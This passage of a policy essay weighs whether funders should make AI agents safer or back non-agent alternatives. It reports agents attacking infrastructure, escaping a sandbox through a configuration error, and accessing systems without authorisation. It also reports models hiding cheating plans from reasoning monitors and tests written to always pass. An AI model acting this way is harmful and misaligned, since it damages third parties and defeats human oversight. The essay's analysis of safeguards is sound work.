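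The incident is only indirect evidence about the agents that customers use. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. But the problem extended beyond one test, and by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

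### What changed afterwards

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused reinforcement training of the latest models it intended to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

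These decisions were costly, but they affected training, tests and an unreleased model. Agents that customers already used were bringing in large usage-based revenues, and changing those agents would be a better test of whether the knowledge had come early enough to act on.

The change most relevant to future products is in training, where OpenAI says it is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If this works, agents will hand more decisions back to people. OpenAI hasn't shown how much difference it makes in ordinary jobs, where the task is workable but someone else should make a particular choice, such as the due date on an invoice.

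Contracts have moved responsibility towards customers. The law firm Dickinson Wright's article *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one of the biggest providers now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. In the earlier refund example, a firm profited from checking an agent's work only if it had to pay for the errors. Terms like these could therefore encourage customers to supervise agents more closely, even if the provider wrote them to protect itself. But they also weaken the provider's reason to prevent mistakes.

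New laws have been slower. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill on 1 October that could make developers and business users liable, including criminally, when their agents hack other systems. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) describes a House bill that would set security standards. The federal proposals had not become law as of late November, according to a summary of a blog post by the lawyer Tam, in *United States*.

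*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found at the end of November that no federal law clearly required companies to report such incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Laws in New York and Illinois will make the usual limit there 72 hours from the start of 2027. But all three states define a critical incident so narrowly that no known breakout has clearly qualified.

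The European Union already requires reports of serious incidents. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether even this attack was reportable.

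Australia promised mandatory reporting and an AI regulator after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a government health data portal in June, according to The News International's *Australia promises changes to criminal law with AI addition*. OpenAI learned of the breach in August. Fischer and Presta report that it took another month to tell the government, and did so by writing to a general public inbox.

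Events in 2026 therefore weakened the dilemma for harms that leave a clear trace. Detailed public evidence appeared within weeks of the attack, and OpenAI could still shut down the main model because no customer depended on it. But for agents already in use, the legal response by the end of November was mostly bills and promises. A gradual loss of skill, or thousands of small decisions that nobody reviewed, would be much harder to detect. As with leaded petrol, a pause after a visible accident can end before anyone has studied the slower harm.

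### Is the dilemma too simple?

Some critics think Collingridge exaggerated both early ignorance and late rigidity. People in the 1920s knew that lead was poisonous, and the physiologist Yandell Henderson publicly warned against putting it in petrol. Similarly, OpenAI had published an example a decade earlier in which a program collected points in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. It knew that AI systems could exploit a scoring method, though not that hundreds of agents would work together to do so. Collingridge's approach allows for such knowledge. Genus and Stirling point out that experience with similar technologies can help people avoid large mistakes before they know the details of a new one.

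Late change can also cost less than its opponents claim. In 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting the lead in leaded petrol by about 90% would cost around $600 million in 1986 and bring benefits several times as large. But most new American cars had by then used unleaded petrol for a decade, so drivers and refiners had already paid much of the cost of switching.

Anticipatory governance is meant to reduce early ignorance by exploring several possible futures with the people they would affect, rather than predicting one. Before a bank releases a payment agent, for example, its staff, customers and regulator could work through a mistake like the $4,800 refund and agree on a payment limit. But Genus and Stirling report that such exercises have often remained marginal to the main decisions. They also warn that participants may discuss how to introduce a technology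 its sponsors have already chosen, without asking whether a different one would be better.

Constructive technology assessment lets outsiders such as insurers and campaign groups take part alongside developers and regulators while engineers are still designing the product. An insurer might refuse to cover the bank's agent without a payment limit, which would give engineers a reason to add one before launch. This happens after people know something about the technology's effects but before it is entrenched. Ordinary citizens, however, tend to have less influence than organisations do. Collingridge also never explained how to decide who counted as affected or how to give them real influence.

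Restricting a useful technology too soon also has drawbacks. The blog post *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation* argues that failing to innovate is irresponsible too. If an agent could save a hospital 500 hours of staff time a month, a two-year ban would deprive the hospital of 12,000 hours and prevent it from learning how the agent performs in real use.

A regulator can apply Collingridge's criteria to its own rules. It could let the hospital's agent book appointments but require a person to approve cancellations, and have the hospital report how often staff overruled the agent. If the rule expired after a year unless the regulator renewed it, an unnecessary restriction would be fairly easy to correct.

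## Improving the dominant approach or backing a different one

A rule requiring a person to approve an agent's cancellations is an attempt to make the agent safer without replacing it. A funder with little money could add similar safeguards to products that people already use, or could support AI systems that aren't agents. A safeguard can reach many users quickly but usually removes only part of the harm. A different kind of system might remove much more, but only if it wins users from products that are far ahead.

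### How Let's Encrypt made web encryption free

Web encryption is the best recent example of a cheap improvement to an established technology. Under plain HTTP, a website and a browser exchange unencrypted text, so anyone on the route between them can read or alter it. HTTPS encrypts the connection. To offer it, a site needs a certificate, which is a file signed by an authority that browsers trust and confirms who controls the web address.

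Aas, Barnes and colleagues report in *Let's Encrypt* that a basic one-year certificate from the five largest paid authorities cost an average of $178 in 2015. Administrators often needed more than an hour to install one, and they had to repeat the work every year or so. A 2013 study found that only 45% of certificates were on correctly configured servers.

Two groups that wanted to automate all this joined forces in 2013 and founded a non-profit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG). Their hardest problem was trust, because a new authority can wait years for its credentials to reach most devices. Buying an established authority's credentials would have cost between $1 million and $8 million. ISRG instead persuaded an existing authority, IdenTrust, to vouch for its certificates, and acknowledges that it couldn't have launched its service otherwise (ISRG, 2025).

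Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, receives a random code, and puts the code in a file at an agreed address on the site. Let's Encrypt fetches the file to confirm that the applicant controls the site. The certificate lasts 90 days, and the program can renew it automatically. Because the process needs no human work at either end, each extra certificate costs almost nothing. ISRG, the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, spent about $3 million in 2018 and had issued 538 million certificates by January 2019.

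*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS rose from 30–45% of page loads in Google's Chrome browser in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. ISRG (2019) gives lower worldwide figures, with a rise from 39% to over 80% in four years, although ISRG's ten-year account puts the starting share below 30%.

Let's Encrypt's own certificates protected only 3.6% of the secure connections that Aas and colleagues counted among users of Firefox's test version, because the most popular sites mostly used other authorities. If the same share applied to page loads when 80% were encrypted, it would explain about three of the 41 percentage points gained since 2015. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, by Felt, Barnes and colleagues, lists other causes of the growth. Google's search ranking slightly favoured HTTPS, browsers reserved some features for encrypted sites and warned people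 against typing passwords into unencrypted ones, and the White House ordered federal websites to switch. In *A Note from our Executive Director*, Aas (2025) doesn't claim all the credit for Let's Encrypt.

The larger contribution may have been to make this pressure reasonable. A browser that warned people away from every unencrypted site in 2014 would have punished small sites for not buying an expensive certificate. Once certificates were free, site owners had much less excuse for not using one. Browser makers still moved slowly. Chrome added an optional warning before unencrypted sites in 2022 and didn't turn it on for everyone until October 2026.

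A more ambitious project, DANE, was never widely adopted. It would have let sites prove their identity through the internet's domain name system, but browsers and sites each had little reason to adopt it until the other did. Let's Encrypt avoided this problem because its certificates worked in nearly every existing browser from the first day.

The improvement was also narrow. HTTPS protects the connection to a site but doesn't show that the site is honest. Phishing sites trick people into giving away passwords, and Aas and colleagues note that by some measures more than half of them use HTTPS.

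### Asking people to approve what agents do

The obvious safeguard for an agent is to make it ask for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that products ask users to approve single actions, whole plans, finished changes to files, or wider access. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask before every file change and command. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced an alternative in which an automated check decides whether each action may go ahead (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). It has since made this the default for its individual and team plans.

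Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* justifies the change partly by reporting that users approve 97% of permission prompts. If 3% of an agent's requests were bad, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. A better test is to include commands known to be dangerous and see who stops them. According to the blog Hyrax, people in Anthropic's test stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%, while the automated check stopped 89%. People stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

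At those rates, people would let through 864 of every 1,000 dangerous commands, and the automated check would let through 110. If a person also reviewed those 110 and caught them at her usual rate, she would stop only 15 more.

Anthropic designed both the product and the test, and it earns more when agents run for longer. But users' complaints provide similar evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what would happen. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

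An automated check for danger would still let the agent in the invoice example set the due date to the last day of February, because that isn't dangerous. Auto mode could therefore prevent more damage than tired reviewers do while leaving fewer decisions to people. The plan is a better place to ask people about such choices. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of single prompts. Some rejections may be matters of taste, but people at least seem to read the plans, so a toolmaker could put the due date at the top.

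Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026) reports that nearly 95% of desktop users don't see Chrome's new warning about insecure sites in a given week. Google could introduce the warning without interrupting most people because almost every site had already switched to HTTPS. This suggests that an agent's questions might have to be similarly rare to be useful. Agents would need to become safe enough by default that a question signaled something unusual.

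Buyers can also test whether approval works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve everything automatically, an agent is more autonomous in practice than its owner's policy states. It recommends inserting proposals that contain a material error, blocking them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers notice. Such research needn't be expensive. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four approval screens using 960 decisions by 80 unpaid volunteers. Two of the screens arrange the same facts differently, so the researchers can separate the effect of layout from that of information.

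### Safeguards that don't rely on a reviewer's attention

Limiting an agent's permissions works even when nobody is monitoring it. If a refund tool can't pay out more than the price of the order, a $48 refund can't become $4,800. A sandbox applies the same idea to a whole computer, though the Hugging Face incident showed that agents can escape from one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. This configuration work is the obstacle most like the old certificates, which were also tedious to set up and easy to get wrong. A small team could write tested limits for the hundred most common business tools and release them for free in a form that existing agents load automatically.

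Readable reasoning helps people find out why an agent did something, but only if the text reflects what influenced the agent. In a 2025 test, Anthropic gave its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet hints to the answers to some questions. When the model used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. OpenAI researchers found the same year that penalising a model for writing down its plans to cheat could teach it to hide the plans and keep cheating. A company that wants to monitor a model's reasoning may therefore have to avoid training the model to make that reasoning look good.

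Outside auditors can check all of these safeguards. METR needed OpenAI's permission to read its agents' records, but anyone can buy a coding agent and test its permission limits or approval screens. A funder could publish test results for every major product each quarter, which would give vendors a reason to compete on them.

### From tool AI to Scientist AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* that the research institute, which was preparing for dangerous AI agents, had overlooked "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which calculates a good route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. In his description, a tool and an agent can make the same calculation about which action would best serve some purpose, but the tool then explains the result, while the agent carries out the action.

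That small difference is also the idea's weakness, since a programmer can turn such a tool into an agent by connecting its recommendations to something that acts on them. The independent writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people would have strong reasons to do so. Agents can act faster. If a tool recommends a trade in one second and a person takes 59 seconds to approve it, they make 60 trades an hour, while an agent could make 3,600. Agents can also improve faster, because they choose their own experiments and decide how to use their computing time without waiting for people.

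Coding tools have shifted from chat to agents, roughly as Gwern predicted. But speed is a weak argument for agents where a wrong action has serious consequences and a person can catch it. A hospital, for example, may prefer 60 careful decisions an hour to 3,600 worse ones.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) offered a third possibility. Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a limited task, time and budget. One service could read the order, another calculate the refund and a third make the payment. Together they might do everything a general agent could, without any one of them pursuing a broad goal over a long period. The difficulty is deciding what connects them, because a person makes the work slow, while a program that runs for hours without approval makes the combination an agent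 again, even though each part is narrow.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers behind the revival of neural networks, and his colleagues proposed a more radical separation in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data and assigns each a probability. An inference program uses these theories to answer questions, also with probabilities. Neither part has goals or any means of acting. The system could help scientists interpret results and choose experiments. It could also serve as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to do harm and blocks it if the risk is too high.

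Someone still has to define harm and choose the limit. Suppose the guardrail estimates a 2% chance that a customer has already received her $48 refund. A limit of 1% would block the refund, while a limit of 5% would allow it. A stricter limit prevents more mistakes but also delays refunds for more honest customers. Either limit is useless if the probabilities are wrong.

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, with about $30 million to develop the idea. That would have funded ISRG for ten years at its 2018 spending level, but issuing certificates is much cheaper than training a leading AI model. The Scientist AI paper is a research plan, so it has no measured success rate to compare with the 89% reported for Anthropic's automated check. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Bengio and colleagues, tests some of the mathematics on a small scale.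 It derives limits on the probability of harm and tests them in a simulated gambling game, which is much simpler than judging whether a real payment is a mistake.

| Design | What it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with safeguards | Most of the speed and saved labour | Certainty that a person made the important choices |
| Tool AI | The user's control over each action | Speed, and learning from its own actions |
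| Limited services | Clear boundaries around each task | Easy handling of jobs that cross those boundaries |
| Scientist AI | Independent judgement about risk | Any ability to act, and probably some speed and computing power |

### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose a grant for safeguards has a 20% chance of success and would cut the harm from AI agents by 5%, for an expected reduction of 1 percentage point (0.20 × 5). Suppose the same grant to a non-agent system has a 1% chance of making that system widely used, which would cut the harm by 60%, for an expected reduction of 0.6 points (0.01 × 60). Because the non-agent system would cut the harm by twelve times as much, it needs one twelfth the chance of success, or about 1.7%, for the two grants to be equal.

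These numbers are all invented, and the result is very sensitive to the alternative's chance, which is the hardest to estimate. A funder who puts that chance between 0.3% and 3% gets a result between 0.18 and 1.8 points, and no available evidence would narrow that range much. The calculation still shows how the ranking changes as a window closes.

| State of the contest (invented numbers) | Chance safeguards succeed | Average effect | Chance alternative wins | Average effect |
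|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 10% | 0.5 points | 3% | 1.8 points |
| Agents ahead | 20% | 1.0 points | 1% | 0.6 points |
| Agents locked in | 20% | 1.0 points | 0.1% | 0.06 points |

Safeguards start with a lower chance of success in this table because a funder may improve a product that soon disappears. Their chance rises once a few products have most of the users. The alternative has its best chance at the beginning, when it needs to win over fewer people.

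An alternative keeps some value after lock-in, because a discontinuity could reopen the competition, as graphics processors did for neural networks. If there is a 5% chance of that, and an alternative kept ready would then have a 10% chance of winning, the combined chance is 0.5% and the average effect is 0.3 points. That may justify supporting a few researchers, but probably not an attempt to compete with today's products.

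### How each strategy affects the other

A safeguard can increase total harm if it makes people use agents much more. In the invented example, safeguards cut the harm per job by 5%, so total harm would rise if the number of jobs grew by more than about 5.3%. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. If the automated check caused that increase, the harm per change would have to fall by at least 20% to keep the total from rising. The customers who chose auto mode may already have been more productive, and the extra code also has value. But Anthropic presents the check as a way to leave agents running for hours, so making agents safer in this way also largely means entrenching them.

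Alternatives can help even if hardly anybody buys them, as General Motors' electric prototype did by encouraging California's regulator. A working system that gave reliable warnings about risky actions could lead hospitals and regulators to demand such warnings from agents. If the alternative in the invented example also had a 10% chance of raising standards enough to cut harm by 5%, its expected benefit would rise from 0.6 to 1.1 points. That would make it slightly better than the safeguards, even with only a 1% chance of replacing agents.

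Scientist AI could both improve the dominant approach and support a different one. If its guardrail works, its first customers will probably be companies that run agents. Their money could pay for the research, but each agent that the guardrail makes acceptable would reduce demand for a system that only gives advice.

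## Is the choice between assistants and agents still open in late 2026?

Whether a funder should make agents safer or back an alternative depends partly on how dominant agents already are, which in late 2026 varies with the kind of work. In software development, agents have become the leading way to use AI, although firms still differ widely in how closely they supervise them. Consumers and most other office workers still mainly use chat, and they could either keep doing so or switch to agents.

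In Arthur's model, the sign of lock-in would be that people who would prefer an assistant choose agents anyway. Usage figures don't measure this directly, so the table combines several indirect signs.

| Indicator | If the window were open | If agents had closed it | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Many people still choose chat | Few people use chat for work an agent could do | Open, with chat far ahead among consumers |
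| Sessions | Chat grows alongside agents | Chat shrinks as agents grow | Probably open, since use of chat apps is growing |
| Tokens | The leader depends on which tokens one counts | Agents lead on every count | Agents lead in total but not always in output |
| Spending | Firms cut back on agents that cost too much | Firms keep paying even when agents don't save money | Concentrated in coding, and many firms have cut back |
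| Supervision | Firms vary in what a person must approve | Nearly all agents run without approval | Open |
| Product variety | Rivals divide the work differently | Rivals copy one division and drop the others | Open for consumers, narrowing in coding |
| Specialised investment | New equipment helps both about equally | New equipment pays off only with agents | Moving towards agents |
| Legal commitments | Short contracts, and laws that suit either | Long contracts, or laws that assume agents | Open |

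### Why token counts mislead

OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of AI models. In August 2026 agents used 7.3 trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter and people used 1.4 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) reports that agents first overtook people on 6 February and were using about seven times as many tokens by the last week of September. People's use still rose 2.8-fold between February and August, while agents' use rose 14-fold.

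Each month, OpenRouter classifies every API key, the code that identifies a customer's program, as agentic, human or mixed. It infers the category from seven signals, including how often the program calls tools, how many turns each conversation has and how quickly one request follows another. The published signals don't show whether anybody approved what the agent did, and an agent that often waits for approval may look human because of the pauses. The comparison between agents and people also leaves out the mixed keys, whose use grew 4.7-fold over the same months.

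A bigger problem is that agents and people use different kinds of tokens. An agent resends its whole history to the model at every step, so just under 90% of agents' tokens in September were cached, meaning the provider had already processed them and charged much less to reuse them. Only about 1% were output, including the model's reasoning, compared with about 12% in people's chats. With these shares, we can compare the same traffic in other units and apply the rule that a dominant design must hold more than half of its market for four years.

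| Unit | Agents' share, late September | Earliest date agents could complete four years |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 88% | February 2030 |
| Estimated bill | 55–61% | About August 2030 |
| Output tokens | 37% | Not yet above half |
| Tasks, if each agent task takes 1,000 times the tokens | 0.7% | Not yet above half |

For every 100 tokens that people used, agents used 700. About 12 of those 100 tokens were output, compared with about 7 of the 700, so people still received most of the models' output.

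This estimate of the bill assumes everyone pays the list price of Claude Sonnet 5. At that price, OpenRouter puts the cost of a million agent tokens at about $0.51. A million chat tokens would cost $2.28 to $2.96, depending on how many were cached. At August's ratio of agent to human tokens, agents would account for 47–54% of the bill, so their share may have passed half only around then.

The multiplier of 1,000 comes from research at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, summarised in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026). Dividing agents' 7.3 trillion tokens in August by 1,000 gives 0.0073 trillion, compared with people's 1.4 trillion, so agents would have done about 0.5% of the tasks. But the researchers compared coding agents with chat and reasoning about code, and their multiplier may be far too high for an agent that books a table. Token use varied by up to 30 times even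 when the same agent repeated the same task.

If an agent's task took 100 times as many tokens as a person's, agents would have done 6.5% of the tasks in late September. If it took 10 times as many, they would have done 41%, and they would have done a majority only if it took less than seven times as many. Counting tasks also has a weakness, because one agent task, such as repairing an invoice program, may replace an afternoon of questions.

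Growth in tokens also overstates growth in spending. Walker's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* reports that OpenRouter's weekly total rose from about half a trillion tokens in January 2025 to 164 trillion in late September 2026. The average price of a million tokens fell from $0.77 to $0.14 over the same period, so use grew about 330-fold and spending about 60-fold. Some of the use may have been for show, since IDC (2026) reports that some engineering teams measured success by the number of tokens they used and a few companies kept leaderboards.

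OpenRouter's traffic also comes mostly from developers' programs, while most people who chat with AI use an app such as ChatGPT. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) puts the platform's October total at 790 trillion tokens. Google alone was handling about four times as many each month by May, according to Mint's *Google built the answer to your AI bill*.

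### Output tokens and sessions

Output tokens are a better measure of work because they exclude rereading. TechRadar's *The EU’s next chapter in AI is agentic* describes an OpenAI report in which agents produced 55% of the output tokens among the company's business customers in the European Union, ranging from 22% in Slovenia to 85% in Lithuania. These are shares of output, not of firms or tasks. If an agent's task produced 20 times as much output as a chat request, agents would have done about 6% of the tasks. If agents first passed half of output in 2026, they couldn't complete four years above that level before 2030.

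Measuring use by sessions favours chat over agents. The marketing agency Graphite estimates that six AI assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, had 76 billion sessions in September, up 37% from a year earlier. According to Search Engine Journal, the estimate combines website visits and mobile app sessions but leaves out desktop apps, for which Graphite found no reliable data. It therefore misses much of the work that programmers give to agents on their own computers. It also counts a visit that starts an hour of unsupervised work the same as a visit to ask one simple question.

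ChatGPT turned four on 30 November 2026. Graphite's figures don't separate chat from agents, so they can't show whether chat has passed the four-year test as measured by sessions.

### What agents do on Sundays

Agents that needed no supervision could work through the weekend. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, a note for the payments company Ramp, Stevens and Kharazian (2026) looked for such work in businesses' token use. Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5% share of card transactions. If agents did all the work and never stopped, each day's share would be about 14.3%. Stevens and Kharazian conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

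But the weekly pattern is weak evidence of supervision. A supervised agent stops at the weekend because its supervisor does, but an unsupervised agent may also stop because it has no work. A reader of Kharazian's newsletter version pointed out that if customers' requests arrive from Monday to Friday, an agent that answered them all without supervision would still do most of its work on those days. An agent that a programmer starts on Tuesday morning and never checks would also add to weekday use.

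A 6.3% Sunday share is also consistent with agents doing a lot of work around the clock. Agents that never stop would do one-seventh of their work, or 14.3%, on Sundays. If 3% of all other AI use falls on Sundays, these agents could account for 29% of tokens, because 0.29 × 14.3% + 0.71 × 3% is about 6.3%. If other use stopped completely on Sundays, they could account for 44%.

The fall in Sunday's share is more informative than its level, because it suggests that weekday work grew faster than work around the clock. Sunday use may still have grown. If total use had tripled over the year, Sunday's tokens would have nearly doubled even as their share fell to 6.3%. The pattern may also not hold for all firms. Ramp Economics Lab said in the summer that its daily token data came from companies using its token-tracking product, and that these companies lean slightly towards technology.

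Ramp's and OpenRouter's findings are compatible if employees start most agents at their desks. Ramp distinguishes agentic use from unsupervised use, because in another note in November it used cached tokens as a sign of agents. To measure supervision, a researcher would need to know who started each job and who checked the result before it took effect.

### Other evidence of supervision

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* reports that Anthropic classified 52% of a November 2025 sample of conversations with its Claude models as "augmentation", in which the user guides and reviews the work, and 45% as "automation", in which the user largely hands it over. Automation was more common among companies that connected their own software to Claude.

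This split differs from the one between assistants and agents. Someone who asks a chatbot for a finished email and sends it unread has automated the task, and a programmer who corrects an agent's plan three times is still collaborating. The sample also predates most of the agent products of 2026. Google's ATLAS study of 15 million interactions with the company's own AI products similarly found that use at work was "overwhelmingly collaborative", with little automation of whole tasks.

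A few teams have gone much further. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team at the software company StrongDM whose rules forbid people to write or review code. People supply specifications and scenarios, and agents write and test the program until it meets them. Willison asks how such a team can know that its software works, since an agent that writes its own tests can write ones that always pass. The team is evidence that some firms will give up human review altogether, but it doesn't show how many.

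### Coding, other office work and consumers

Coding has moved furthest towards agents. The Decoder reports that software development accounted for nearly half of agents' tool calls through Anthropic's public interface. Customer service, sales, finance and online retail each accounted for only a few percent, and simple chat requests still dominated in those fields. Engineering teams account for most of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Cursor has more agent users than autocomplete users.

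A small funder is unlikely to persuade programmers to go back to pasting code from a chat box, but how closely programmers supervise agents is still undecided. StrongDM's team reviews no code, while many other programmers approve a plan before the agent starts. Anthropic changed its default for approving actions during 2026. A better approval screen or a published test of review could influence how much supervision becomes normal.

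The choice is more open in other office work. In a McKinsey survey cited by Tom's Hardware, 40% of respondents from large organisations said they were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But PPC Land reports that 49% of the 2,145 senior leaders surveyed by the accounting firm KPMG had scaled back agents when the costs exceeded the value, so those firms were evidently not locked in to the agents they cut.

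Spending can't show how many ordinary firms use agents. Kharazian reports that in October the median firm in Ramp's data spent $16.32 per employee on AI, while the top 1% spent a median of about $10,200. The $16.32 is roughly the price of a chat subscription, but at $0.51 per million tokens it would also pay for about 60 agent jobs of 500,000 tokens each.

Office habits can change quickly when a vendor changes its product. OpenAI reports that small and medium-sized European businesses increased their use of agents more than eightfold in under six months, and TechRadar places the sharpest rise around the launch of ChatGPT Work, an agent inside the ChatGPT app. This suggests that the choice between assistants and agents is still open, but mainly to the vendor's product team. An outsider's best chance may be to influence the default settings that team chooses, or the terms on which a large customer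 agrees to buy.

Consumer agents are newer. PYMNTS's *Consumer AI Agents Put the Subscription Economy on Notice* (2026) describes agents that can access people's inboxes, browsers and payment accounts and cancel unused subscriptions. The most autonomous products have had mixed results. According to an article on Freedom Bunker, SpaceXAI's Grok Bot, which gives each agent its own computer in the cloud, grew from fewer than 100,000 daily users in early September to more than 600,000 by 26 October. Musk then called the cost of serving it "unsustainably high relative to revenue". OpenAI let people buy products inside ChatGPT from September 2025 but scaled the feature back six months later.

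OpenAI says it has 1.2 billion weekly users, so consumers could conceivably be locked in to chat. That lock-in seems unlikely to last, because OpenAI can add an agent to an app people already use. They wouldn't have to switch companies, learn a new layout or give up asking questions.

### Interface, harness and training

The three groups use many of the same models, but the interface and harness can develop separately for each.

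| | Interface | Harness | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Narrowing, as more tools put agents first | Open on when a person must approve | Probably narrowing |
| Other office work | Open, with chat still common | Open | Depends partly on coding |
| Consumers | Open, with chat far ahead | Open | Depends partly on coding |

Developers still disagree about how closely to tie a harness to one model. In Sequoia Capital's *Factory's Matan Grinberg*, the head of the coding company Factory argues that a harness built for any model works better than one designed together with a particular model. He sells the first kind, so his claim needs independent testing. The answer matters to small builders because a harness that works with any model lets them set their own approval rules without a laboratory's cooperation.

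Usage data contain almost no information about training, so the last column is based on developers' incentives. Coding tasks are easy to grade automatically, which gives developers a reason to train models on them. If models learn from these tasks to finish work without checking with the user, the agents sold to consumers and office workers may do the same. OpenAI plans to reward models for asking for clarification, which suggests that companies can still change this.

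Investment in equipment is moving more clearly towards agents. The median provider on OpenRouter cached 44% of agents' prompt tokens in January and 85% in September. At Sonnet 5's prices, caching cuts the cost of a million agent tokens by 75%, from $2.08 to $0.51, but would cut the cost of chat by at most 23%. Agent traffic gives providers a reason to improve caching, and better caching makes agents cheaper, which is a form of increasing returns.

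Caching helps supervised agents too, although perhaps less. If the provider clears the stored text while an agent waits an hour for approval, the customer must pay full price to process it again. The provider could prevent this by keeping the text longer, but that would use more memory.

### Readings that would change the judgement

The window for steering coding tools would look nearly closed, even on how people supervise agents, if toolmakers removed the option to approve plans or if records from many firms showed that people reviewed fewer than one in ten changes before release. It would look more open if programmers who had used agents for a year went back to chat or autocomplete for much of their work.

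For office work, a repeat of KPMG's survey would help show whether the choice is still open. If many firms still found that agents cost more than they were worth, but only 5% had scaled them back, the others might no longer have the staff or software to do the work another way. New laws or long contracts could also change the outlook. The federal bills on agents had not passed by late November, and large buyers have mostly avoided long commitments. A law requiring a person to approve payments would protect supervised agents, while ten-year government contracts for unsupervised agents would put supervised ones at a disadvantage.

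A rise in Sunday's share towards 14% would be evidence of more work around the clock, but researchers would have to rule out cheaper weekend processing as the cause. Google Cloud already describes an "Economy" option that postpones agents' jobs to quieter hours. If many customers used it, Sunday's share could rise even if employees still planned every job on Friday and reviewed it on Monday.

The most useful figure on consumer use would be how many people keep an agent switched on after their chat app makes it the default. If nearly everyone kept it on and let it make purchases without asking, chat's current lead would matter little. If most people switched it off, a default alone would not change their habits.

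Memory prices may provide a harder test. Providers must hold cached text in memory, and Tom's Hardware reports that the chipmaker Micron expects shortages to worsen in 2027 and 2028, which could make agents more expensive. If firms then moved some jobs back to chat, even coding would be less settled than it now appears. If they kept using agents that no longer saved them money, because nobody remembered how to do the work or the old tools were gone, that would be much stronger evidence of lock-in than any count of tokens.
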